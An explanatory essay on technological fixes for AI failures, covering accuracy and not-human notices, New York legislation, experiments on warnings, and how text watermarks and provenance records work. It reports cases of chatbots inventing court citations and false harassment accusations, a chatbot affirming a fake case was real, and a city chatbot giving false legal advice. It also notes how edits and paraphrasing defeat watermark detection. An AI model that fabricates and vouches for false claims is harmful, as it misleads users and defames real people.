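# Why simple technical fixes for AI failures keep returning in policy debates

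## What a technological fix is and when one works

A technological fix is an attempt to solve a social problem with a device or technique instead of by changing how people behave or how institutions work. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term in 1965, and engineers, officials and their critics have argued about the idea since. In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), technological fixes are usually short proposals for dealing with false or deceptive output, such as warning the user, marking the output or checking the facts. Some of these proposals work for some purposes.

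A 2023 court case shows what technical fixes for AI failures are meant to prevent. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used the chatbot ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and the brief his firm filed cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the answer that it was. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

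ChatGPT runs on a generative model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text, images or sound and uses them to produce new material of the same kind. A language model is a generative model for text. It builds an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. An invented citation has the same form as a real one, so it can be just as likely a continuation, and the basic process doesn't check whether either exists. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Models for images, video and sound make a different failure possible, the deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered material that falsely appears to show a real person or event. Hallucinations are mostly accidental, but people make deepfakes on purpose, and someone who wants to deceive has a reason to remove any mark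 that identifies the material as fake.

Two parties could act on such failures. The provider is the company that makes a generative AI system available, and the deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system to produce or publish something. In the Avianca case OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was the provider and the law firm was the deployer. Five remedies come up again and again, some aimed at one party and some at the other:

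- Notices tell users, on the chatbot's own interface, that it is not human or may be wrong.
- Watermarks are patterns in the output itself, usually imperceptible, that a matching detector can find later.
- Labels are visible statements, shown with a piece of content, that AI made or altered it.
- Fact-checking layers sit between the model and the user and test the model's claims against sources.
- Output filters block or alter a model's output when software judges it harmful.

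### Weinberg's case for the fix

Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the US government's nuclear research centre in Tennessee, got the idea from a riot. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, reconstructs the story from his letters. In August 1965, two days after a week of unrest in the Watts neighbourhood of Los Angeles, Weinberg wrote to a White House science adviser proposing to air-condition slum dwellings, because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. In a second letter, he estimated the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He told a colleague at Harvard that this "Cheap Technological Fix" was superficial and possibly heartless, but might just work. He hoped air conditioners would make another riot less likely for long enough that deeper social changes could take hold, though he did not expect them to end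 the grievances behind the riots.

Weinberg developed the idea of a technological fix in two speeches. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether complicated social problems had quick fixes, and counted a fix as successful if it either eliminated the problem or changed it enough to make it easier to resolve. A few weeks later, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) specified that eliminating the problem should require no change in people's social attitudes. Weinberg (1978) gave the tidiest definition in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, where a fix resolves a societal problem by skilful use of technology "with little or no alteration of social behavior".

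Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people, each acting alone, behave in a way that society finds unacceptable. Solving it by what he called social engineering (law, education, moral appeal) means persuading all of them to give up something they want now for a later gain. A technological solution requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, Weinberg argued, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. It is also easier to tell when a technological project has succeeded, because a rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't, while there is no clear point at which a city has been renewed enough.

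Needing so few decisions has a drawback. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* points out that a small group generally controls how a fix is developed, and argues that the people who will live with the result should have a say well before the work is finished.

Weinberg's comparison of two contraceptives is more useful for AI than his grander examples, which included the hydrogen bomb as a fix for war. The pill works only if a woman stays motivated to take it every day, while an intrauterine device requires one decision. She still has to accept the device, so the social part of the problem is smaller but not gone. Fixes can be ranked by how much they still require of people. A notice on a chatbot requires about as much as the pill, or more, because it has no effect unless a reader acts on it. A filter inside the system requires almost nothing of the user.

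Weinberg also conceded much of what his critics would say. He wrote in 1966 that technological solutions tend to be incomplete and "to replace one social problem with another". Technology could give social engineering more time, but would never replace it. By 1978 he was describing a "band-aid society" in which people apply fixes over earlier fixes. But he thought that social remedies had side effects too. The United States had cut its speed limit to 55 miles per hour to save oil. Weinberg credited the change with saving perhaps 10,000 lives a year, but still counted the drivers' lost time as a real drawback that a more efficient car would have avoided.

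Weinberg's examples have held up unevenly. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, whom Johnston quotes, readily accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine as sane fixes, but objected to treating poverty as the same sort of problem. Cigarette filters have done worse. Weinberg thought them obviously better than laws or health campaigns against smoking, according to Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*. Filters and other design changes lowered the tar that laboratory smoking machines measured. But smokers, unlike the machines, drew harder and more often to get their nicotine, and in 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that decades of such changes had meaningfully reduced disease.

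### Solutionism is a criticism

In the 1966 speeches, Weinberg observed that a "crisp and beautiful" technological solution helps people focus on the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it. He seems to have meant this as a point in technology's favour, but the writer Evgeny Morozov sees it as a large part of what goes wrong with technological fixes.

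Morozov calls the error solutionism. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), excerpted in Policy Options, he defines it as an ideology that recasts complex social situations as neat problems with computable solutions, or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise. He took the word, which he calls "unabashedly pejorative", from architecture and urban planning.

The two ideas overlap but concern different mistakes. Someone who objects to a technological fix typically accepts the problem and doubts that the device will solve it. Morozov objects to how the problem is described. He argues that solutionists presume problems they should investigate, and that some of what they want to remove, such as ambiguity in politics, may be worth keeping. His main example is online education. A course that delivers facts cheaply to hundreds of thousands of students does solve a problem, but not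 the problem of educating them if education means learning to think critically about an issue. He also worries that quick and cheap results can reduce support for slower and more demanding reforms.

In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, Morozov tells the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that he objects to favoring apps that regulate users at the expense of laws that regulate industries. He also says that he locks his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer so that he can write. When Schüll asked whether this was the kind of private technical solution he attacks, he more or less agreed. The safe doesn't change the companies that make it necessary, but it does help him write, and a fix can be worth having for that limited benefit.

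"Technological fix" has picked up much of the scorn that Morozov built into his own term. In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) want to make it neutral again. They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives to change individual behaviour, and that requires no change in social norms. They leave open whether it works, partly because past failures make another failure more likely but not certain. The neutral sense is better for policy because a legislator needs to find out whether a given fix will work, and if failure is part of the definition, that question is already settled.

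### Why vaccines work better than reading lessons

The best-known attempt to say in advance which problems suit a technological fix is "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", a short 2008 article in *Nature* by Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, and the economist Richard Nelson. They compared protecting children from disease with teaching them to read, two goals that nearly everyone shares and that have attracted a great deal of research. Vaccination has made enormous progress, but no method of teaching reading has become dominant widely or for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that the teaching of reading had improved, even over a century.

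Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship connecting problem to solution. Nearly everything that makes a vaccine work is in the vial. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the pair stressed that vaccination routinely succeeds despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system" in the United States. A reading method depends much more on the teacher's training, the school's organisation and the child's circumstances. The best approach therefore varies heavily with context, as Hill explains in *Three rules for technological fixes*.

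The second rule is that people must be able to assess a fix's effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria. Polio is the clearest case. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, recalls that the United States had almost 58,000 cases in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. Such clear results let doctors, parents, insurers and regulators work toward the same goal without first agreeing about much else. Vaccines have met moral and practical opposition from the start, but it has not stopped their long-term advance. But Pielke notes that once a disease has vanished, people no longer see the evidence that the vaccine works.

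The third rule is that research and development is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. For vaccination, that core is more than two centuries old and came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, well before anyone understood immunity. Researchers have been improving it ever since, but teaching has no equivalent core for them to improve.

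When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson say that backers of research on it should describe the work honestly, as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. Not everyone will accept the answers the rules produce. Applying them to climate change led Sarewitz and Nelson to favour research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-emission energy, a conclusion that Hill expected to start an argument.

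### Four conditions for an AI fix

The three rules were written to guide research spending, but they also apply to AI proposals. A legislator deciding whether to require a watermark or a warning more immediately needs to know whether the tool, in use, will reduce the harm it targets. It will do so only if four conditions hold: the tool is accurate, it covers the cases that cause harm, it changes what people or systems do, and that change reduces the harm. Once a vaccine is injected, most of this happens inside the body, but with most AI fixes the later steps depend on people the tool does not control.

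Describing a tool's accuracy takes more than one number. For a detector, which is software that judges whether content came from an AI system, the detection rate is the share of AI-made items it correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags. The same two measures apply to a filter that looks for harmful output. A seller can quote an impressive detection rate and leave out the false positives, but a tool that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Even with both rates, a user cannot judge how far to trust a flag without knowing the base rate, which is the share of all checked items that the tool should flag. If that share is small, most flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low.

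The Avianca case shows how a fix can meet the first condition and fail the third. When Schwartz did his research, ChatGPT's opening screen warned that it might occasionally generate incorrect information. The warning was correct and was placed in front of a user who was about to rely on invented cases, but it did not stop him. Schwartz later told the court that he had not believed the site could make cases up, and the brief was filed. This is only one case, and experiments would be needed to measure how often people ignore such warnings.

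The conditions also multiply, so a low success rate on any one of them limits the whole benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool alerts viewers to deepfakes. It can read the output of the generators behind half of the harmful fakes, and it detects 90 per cent of those. One in five viewers who see an alert stops believing the fake, and half of those changes of mind prevent some harm. If these shares are independent, the tool prevents 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 of the harm, or 4.5 per cent. A perfect detector would raise that to 5 per cent, while getting two in five viewers to stop believing the fake would raise it to 9 per cent with the same detector.

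## Notices that a chatbot is a machine or may be wrong

The warning that failed to stop Steven Schwartz was an accuracy notice. Lawmakers also require not-human notices, which tell users that they are talking to a machine. Lawmakers propose accuracy notices so that fewer people act on false statements, while most laws on not-human notices are meant to prevent impersonation. Some states now also use not-human notices to keep people from depending too heavily on a chatbot for company.

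The case for either notice rests on three premises: users don't know something important about the chatbot, telling them will change how much they rely on it, and relying on it less will prevent harm.

### New York's accuracy-notice bill

In April 2024 a tipster sent the Albany news outlet City & State a screenshot in which Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, described a harassment scandal that never happened. City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024) reports that its journalists then entered the names of more than a dozen state lawmakers, each with the phrase "sexual harassment". For most of them, the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and punishments. When they asked directly whether a lawmaker had been accused, it often answered correctly that it could find no such incident. When they gave the free version of ChatGPT a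 lawmaker's name and the same phrase, it invented nothing. Two of the lawmakers whom Meta AI falsely accused, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, led the legislative panels that consider AI bills.

The state attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Meta the next day. Her office had reproduced the problem and had also been given citations to nonexistent news articles, according to City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024). James asked what Meta was doing to prevent such answers, how the chatbot checked facts, and what the company told users about accuracy. The bill Vanel introduced on 3 May dealt only with disclosure. It would have required a warning that a system's outputs "may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate". City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* reports that Vanel's office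 had reviewed eight commonly used chatbots and found that only half warned users consistently. Vanel wanted developers to keep improving their systems and people "to understand that they're not perfect".

Meta AI already came with such a warning. In response to the original story, a Meta spokesman told City & State that the company shared information in the product to help people understand that it might return "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs", which is nearly what the bill went on to require. The bill might have forced Meta to display its warning more prominently, but a chatbot that complied fully could still have made the same accusations. The people reading the warning were mostly not the lawmakers accused, so it could protect the lawmakers' reputations only if it led those readers to disbelieve the accusations.

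The first bill passed the Senate but ran out of time in the Assembly. Gonzalez reintroduced it in January 2025 as S 934, alongside an Assembly version, A 3411, and the Senate passed S 934 by 60 to 1 that March, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025). After amendments, A 3411 passed the Assembly in January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March.

By then the requirement was weaker. The original text, in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025), called for a "warning" to "consistently apprise the user" of possible errors. The amended version called it a "notice". As Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) explains, legislators also dropped the word "inappropriate" and the demand for consistency, leaving a duty to "clearly and conspicuously" display a notice that outputs may be inaccurate. They did not define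 "conspicuously". But the potential penalty became much larger. According to Byte Back, the original penalty was $25 per user or $100,000, whichever was less, for each calendar year. The final bill set it at $1,000 for every user who did not get the notice, with no stated limit. A company that failed to show the notice to 10,000 people would have faced up to $10 million instead of $100,000.

Technology companies' trade groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) argued in an August letter that a voice system might have to speak a warning before every response, and that people learn to ignore warnings they see too often. CCIA also objected to wording that the legislature had already removed, including the requirement to "consistently apprise" users, but its point about repetition still applied. It further argued that courts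 had allowed required warnings only where the science was beyond dispute, as with cigarettes. That claim is hard to reconcile with a recent ruling, described by Troutman Pepper Locke, in which a federal district court upheld a New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

Hochul vetoed the accuracy-notice bill in November 2026. In a statement on 20 November, she called it "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all". The American Fintech Council's *AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* (2026) had also used the latter phrase. She objected that the bill covered artistic and expressive material that nobody intends as fact, and so might violate free-speech protections. Her objections, as Campbell (2026) reports them in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI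 accuracy warnings*, did not address whether warnings work. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise with her office in 2027.

The bill would have changed little for most people who use chatbots. ChatGPT already displays an accuracy notice, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type. A better argument for a mandate is that companies can withdraw voluntary warnings. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that tested models from OpenAI, Google and other companies on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. Disclaimers that the models were no substitute for professional advice appeared less often than before. Whether this decline matters depends on how the disclaimers affected users.

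### Experiments on accuracy warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on how people handle false answers from chatbots. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A warning directly affects only scepticism, and someone who doubts an answer may still not check it, or may check it and miss the mistake.

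A general warning also looks the same on every answer, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 answers in 100 right, and a warning makes users disregard one answer in ten at random. Out of 100 answers, they would on average reject 0.5 wrong ones and 9.5 correct ones. The warning helps only if it makes people think or check, so that they reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and your own judgement when it isn't.

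Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested for this with 400 American crowdworkers. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about half of it bad, and answered again. A quarter of the participants saw the advice alone, and another quarter saw it followed by a reminder to verify it. The rest saw advice with uncertain words highlighted or with the final answer left for them to work out.

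The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means they followed both equally often. On the LSAT questions, the reminder significantly raised the ratio because people followed more good advice and less bad advice. Neither of the other two designs did this. On the jars, the reminder made people move less towards the advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. It also did not significantly raise the number of correct LSAT answers. Across all the groups, participants got 46.1 per cent of the LSAT questions right after seeing the advice. They would have got 62.1 per cent right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the model had it.

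That is still a better result for warnings than Blanchard and colleagues suggest when they summarize the experiment. They say that the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and they do not mention the exception. The result is also a little surprising, because Bo and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people could not easily look up. A reminder to verify could therefore help mainly by getting people to think again.

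*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students, found no such benefit. The researchers gave the students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers presented an argument for the other and attributed it to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

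The title overstates what this trial can establish. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the data are compatible with a warning that halves the odds of switching and with one that more than doubles them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier research, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The cases were ambiguous by design, so the trial could measure whether students took advice but not whether they were right to reject it.

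Other evidence mostly counts against general warnings. In three experiments on AI-written science texts, *Always Check Important Information!* found that the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text, though the experiments did not measure people's decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe another study in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. More specific help seems to work better. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task, and people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, probably because sources make checking easier.

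Experiments may overstate how well warnings work in ordinary use. Participants in the two trials saw a warning at most three or four times, whereas a regular ChatGPT user may see one every day. Bo and colleagues caution, as CCIA did, that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. That would require the system to estimate its own chance of error, and legislators like static notices partly because they don't require such an estimate.

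A warning can also leave a bad system in service. New York City ran a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about the law, with a disclaimer that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information. Fortune (2024) found that it falsely suggested an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. The city strengthened the disclaimer to say that the answers were not legal advice, but the chatbot kept giving false guidance. A business owner who took the disclaimer seriously would still have had to look up the law, which the chatbot was meant to spare them.

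### Reminders that a companion is not human

If someone mistakes a chatbot for a human customer-service agent, a one-sentence notice can correct them. Maine requires such a notice wherever a reasonable consumer might otherwise be deceived. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule but exempts cases where it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) point out that this exception may leave some of the people most at risk without a notice. Someone who designs a romantic partner on an app such as Character.AI plainly knows that it is artificial, so the company may not have to tell them, even though they can still become dependent on it.

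New York and California have rules for companion chatbots, which companies design for continuing personal or emotional conversation. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, sets the same interval but only for users the company knows are minors, and their reminder must also suggest taking a break. For adults, California requires a notice only where a reasonable person might be misled.

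Repeating the notice makes sense if people gradually forget that they are talking to a machine, or if remembering it weakens their attachment. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, doubt both. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they argue that people who use companion chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and form strong attachments anyway. Frei and Sparzynski connect this to the ELIZA effect, first noticed by researchers in 1966, in which people attribute feelings to a program they know is a machine.

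Laestadius and Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders could do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and they believe it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder might strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken. Reminders could also cause distress. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The pair warn that in extreme cases a reminder might contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite the final message of a young person who had expressed that wish.

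The authors base this argument on research on attachment and self-disclosure and did not test reminders. The message shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused it or how often reminders might cause one. The authors accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want researchers to find out when to send them.

The closest experiment tested the effects of using a companion chatbot, not the effects of reminders. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships among the 183 participants. But people who wanted more social connection tended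 to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

This suggests that how people picture a chatbot matters, which gives some support to reminders. But the experimenters randomised who used Replika, not who saw it as humanlike, so the link could reflect other differences between people. The effects people reported were also not necessarily harmful. And a notice that a chatbot is not human directly corrects only the belief that it is human, which people can lack while still seeing it as humanlike. Wording might influence that broader impression, since *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that messages about language models can change what kind of mind people think the models have. That gives some reason to prefer New York's sentence about emotion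 to a bare statement that the user is talking to AI. But companies also advertise companion apps as caring, and users see much more of the app than of the reminder.

Deciding when to show reminders is even harder. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider confining periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where dependence is most likely to develop. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most damage in those same conversations. A fixed three-hour interval avoids choosing between these views, and only an experiment that varied the timing could settle the question.

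For children, New York has moved from reminders to restrictions on design. On 28 October 2026 Hochul signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, which the attorney general can enforce in court (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that from January 2027 companies may not design chatbots that pretend to be human to children, and must verify users' ages. Four days after announcing her veto of the accuracy notice, Hochul also signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots, discussed in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026). Neither law depends on a child reading a message and acting on it, although the companion rules depend on working age checks.

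### Mandated disclosure and the right to know

Many of these difficulties are older than chatbots. In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued against mandated disclosure in general, using examples from mortgages, medical consent forms and online contracts. They argue that disclosure works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice it, understand it and use it to decide better. Each of these steps often fails, especially the last, because most people don't want to study every decision they make. Better drafting can't do much about this, because a full explanation of something complicated is too long to read and a short one leaves out what matters. Even short notices compete for attention with all the others people see in a day.

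An accuracy notice avoids the problem of length, since anyone can read "may be inaccurate" in a second. But it is short because it leaves out what users would most like to know, whether this particular answer is wrong. The objection about competing notices also applies in full. A 60–1 vote for such a bill fits what Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect, because disclosure costs the public budget almost nothing and few people oppose telling consumers the truth.

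Defenders of disclosure can reply that people have a right to know certain things whether or not it changes what they do. A surgeon should tell a patient about the risks of an operation even if nearly every patient goes ahead. On this view, the fact that medical students changed their diagnoses just as often without an accuracy notice would not be an argument against the notice.

The argument that people have a right to know is strongest for the notice that a chatbot is not human. Someone who believes they are talking to a person misunderstands the whole conversation, and may be confiding in a company's software without knowing it. They have a right to the truth even if they would have continued anyway. But that right supports telling people once, clearly, and answering honestly if they ask, as Utah already requires of mental health chatbots. It gives little support to telling them again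 every three hours, because a user who already knows learns nothing from the reminder. Repeating the notice should require evidence that doing so reduces harm, and if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the reminders may cause some harm themselves.

Users' right to know justifies less than New York's sponsors wanted from accuracy notices. Users are entitled to learn that a chatbot makes things up, and a line on the screen is an easy way to tell them. But the legislators whom Meta AI falsely accused of crimes wanted the accusations to stop, and a notice to users could not stop them.

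## How watermarks and provenance records identify AI-made content

A notice on a chatbot's screen is lost when someone pastes an invented accusation into an email, or saves a fake photograph and posts it elsewhere. Lawmakers who want a remedy that stays with the content often call for watermarking, but they use the word loosely. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, studied 43 American and European bills and laws and six other policy documents. Some used the term only for hidden patterns, some also for attached metadata, and others for every method of tracing where content came from.

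Watermarks, provenance metadata and classifiers support different conclusions. Detecting a provider's watermark gives statistical evidence, often strong, that the provider's system helped make the content. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, that describes how a tool made or changed the content. The signature makes it nearly certain who issued the record, but the record may be incomplete. A classifier looks for patterns typical of AI output and needs no watermark or metadata, but its result is an educated guess.

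Watermarks and provenance records don't show whether content is true. Meta AI's accusations against New York lawmakers would have been just as false with a watermark, and a chatbot's accurate translation can carry the same mark as a fabricated news story.

Classifiers can identify AI-made content well when the task is narrow. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) describes one that recognised about 98 per cent of images from its generator DALL·E 3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 per cent of non-AI images. But the classifier also attributed 5 to 10 per cent of other AI models' images to DALL·E 3. Text is harder to classify. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier because of low accuracy, and Kherraz (2025) writes in *On-Device Watermarking* that such tools have led teachers to falsely accuse countless students. Developers train models to produce text that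 resembles human writing, so as models improve, classifiers may have fewer differences to detect. Watermarking avoids this problem because the provider deliberately adds a signal that a detector can find.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. A text watermark uses this freedom to leave a pattern. In an early scheme, which researchers at the University of Maryland and at OpenAI studied independently according to Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, the model favours some words over others, depending on what came before. It works like this:

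1. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the few tokens just written and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a favoured group and the rest. The division looks random and changes as the text goes on.
2. The software makes the favoured tokens somewhat more likely, and the model then picks one as usual.
3. To test a text later, the detector uses the same key to rebuild the division at each position, and counts how many of the tokens were favoured ones.

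A person writing without the key will also use favoured tokens, but only as often as chance predicts. If the favoured group makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The detector compares this with the number it counted, g:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. So z is the surplus measured in standard deviations.

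Suppose the favoured group is half the vocabulary and a passage has 200 tokens, or about 150 words. An unmarked passage should contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high by luck. A 40-token passage with the same 65 per cent share has 26 favoured tokens, compared with the 20 expected by chance. Its z is only about 1.9, and roughly one unmarked passage in 25 would score that high. With the share fixed, z grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as much text.

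Predictable text carries a weaker mark because the model has fewer free choices. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica" whatever the key would favour. Computer code has many such points, since a different term might break the program. If only a third of the tokens in a program left the model any choice, the share of favoured tokens would fall from 65 to 55 per cent. Over 200 tokens, z would then be 1.4, and raising it to 4.2 again would take 1,800 tokens. Images and sound are generally easier to mark than text because they have far more detail in which to hide a pattern.

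### Does the mark harm the writing?

Favouring some words can make the writing worse. Newer schemes avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. A model normally uses a random number to choose among plausible words. In SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, the secret key and the preceding words determine the choice instead. The model still uses "overcast" and "grey" about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of choices matches the key. Claude's watermark is a version of this method. This family of methods began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

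Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects the quality of answers by watermarking some of its chatbot Gemini's answers to live users. According to Anthropic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers, and people who compared answers side by side in a separate study saw no difference either. This is good evidence for ordinary conversation but weaker evidence for specialised tasks, because a small loss of quality on those tasks could be too small to show in the average.

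### Detection rates and false accusations

In October 2026, OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, and published detection figures for it. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where wording is less flexible.

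Even modest edits can badly weaken detection. In the favoured-word scheme, the detector needs the preceding tokens to rebuild each division, so an edit also disturbs the positions after it. If each division depends on four preceding tokens and an editor changes a quarter of all tokens at random, only about 24 per cent of positions keep both their own token and the four before it. The passage that scored 4.2 would then score about 1.

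Srinivasan considers a false-positive rate of 1 per cent too high for many practical uses, including education. Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 100 of them carry the watermark. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would correctly flag 80 passages and wrongly flag 9. If only 10 passages carried the watermark, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 10, so most of the flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more marked text. Google's detector for SynthID-Text lets its operator set two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for scores between them.

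The operator of a watermark can at least choose this trade-off knowingly. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that the provider controls both how the watermark is embedded and how the detector looks for it. The detector can therefore calculate how likely a score would be without a watermark, so its stated error rate should largely match its real one. This is much harder to guarantee for a classifier, because it relies on traits that human-made content may share with AI-made content.

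A small outside test shows how much watermark detection can depend on the threshold. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated watermarked answers to five prompts with a Google model and SynthID-Text. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten versions that another model had reworded or summarised. But the four originals passed the threshold of 0.52 by less than 0.01, and a threshold of 0.51 would have caught four of the rewritten versions. The researchers didn't test human writing, so we can't tell from their results how many false positives the lower threshold would produce, and five prompts are too few to estimate a detection rate. Their stronger point is that regulators have no shared test of how well a watermark survives changes, so each company can choose its own.

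A determined user can often remove a watermark, and Kherraz cites theoretical work showing that, under some assumptions, this holds for every text watermark.

Even an intact mark indicates only that a model was involved, not that the ideas or the first draft came from one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could leave an AI mark on them. The worry is mostly unfounded for proofreading, since a few corrected words are rarely enough to detect, but it is justified for translation, because Claude chooses every word and the result carries a full watermark. An article written in Portuguese and translated into English by Claude would produce much the same detector result as one Claude wrote entirely.

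### Signed records of a file's history

The main standard for provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity and also known as Content Credentials. When ChatGPT makes an image, OpenAI's software writes a record of which tool made it and when, and computes a digital fingerprint of the image data. It then signs both using a private key that only OpenAI holds. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, confirms that the matching public key belongs to OpenAI, as such authorities do for websites.

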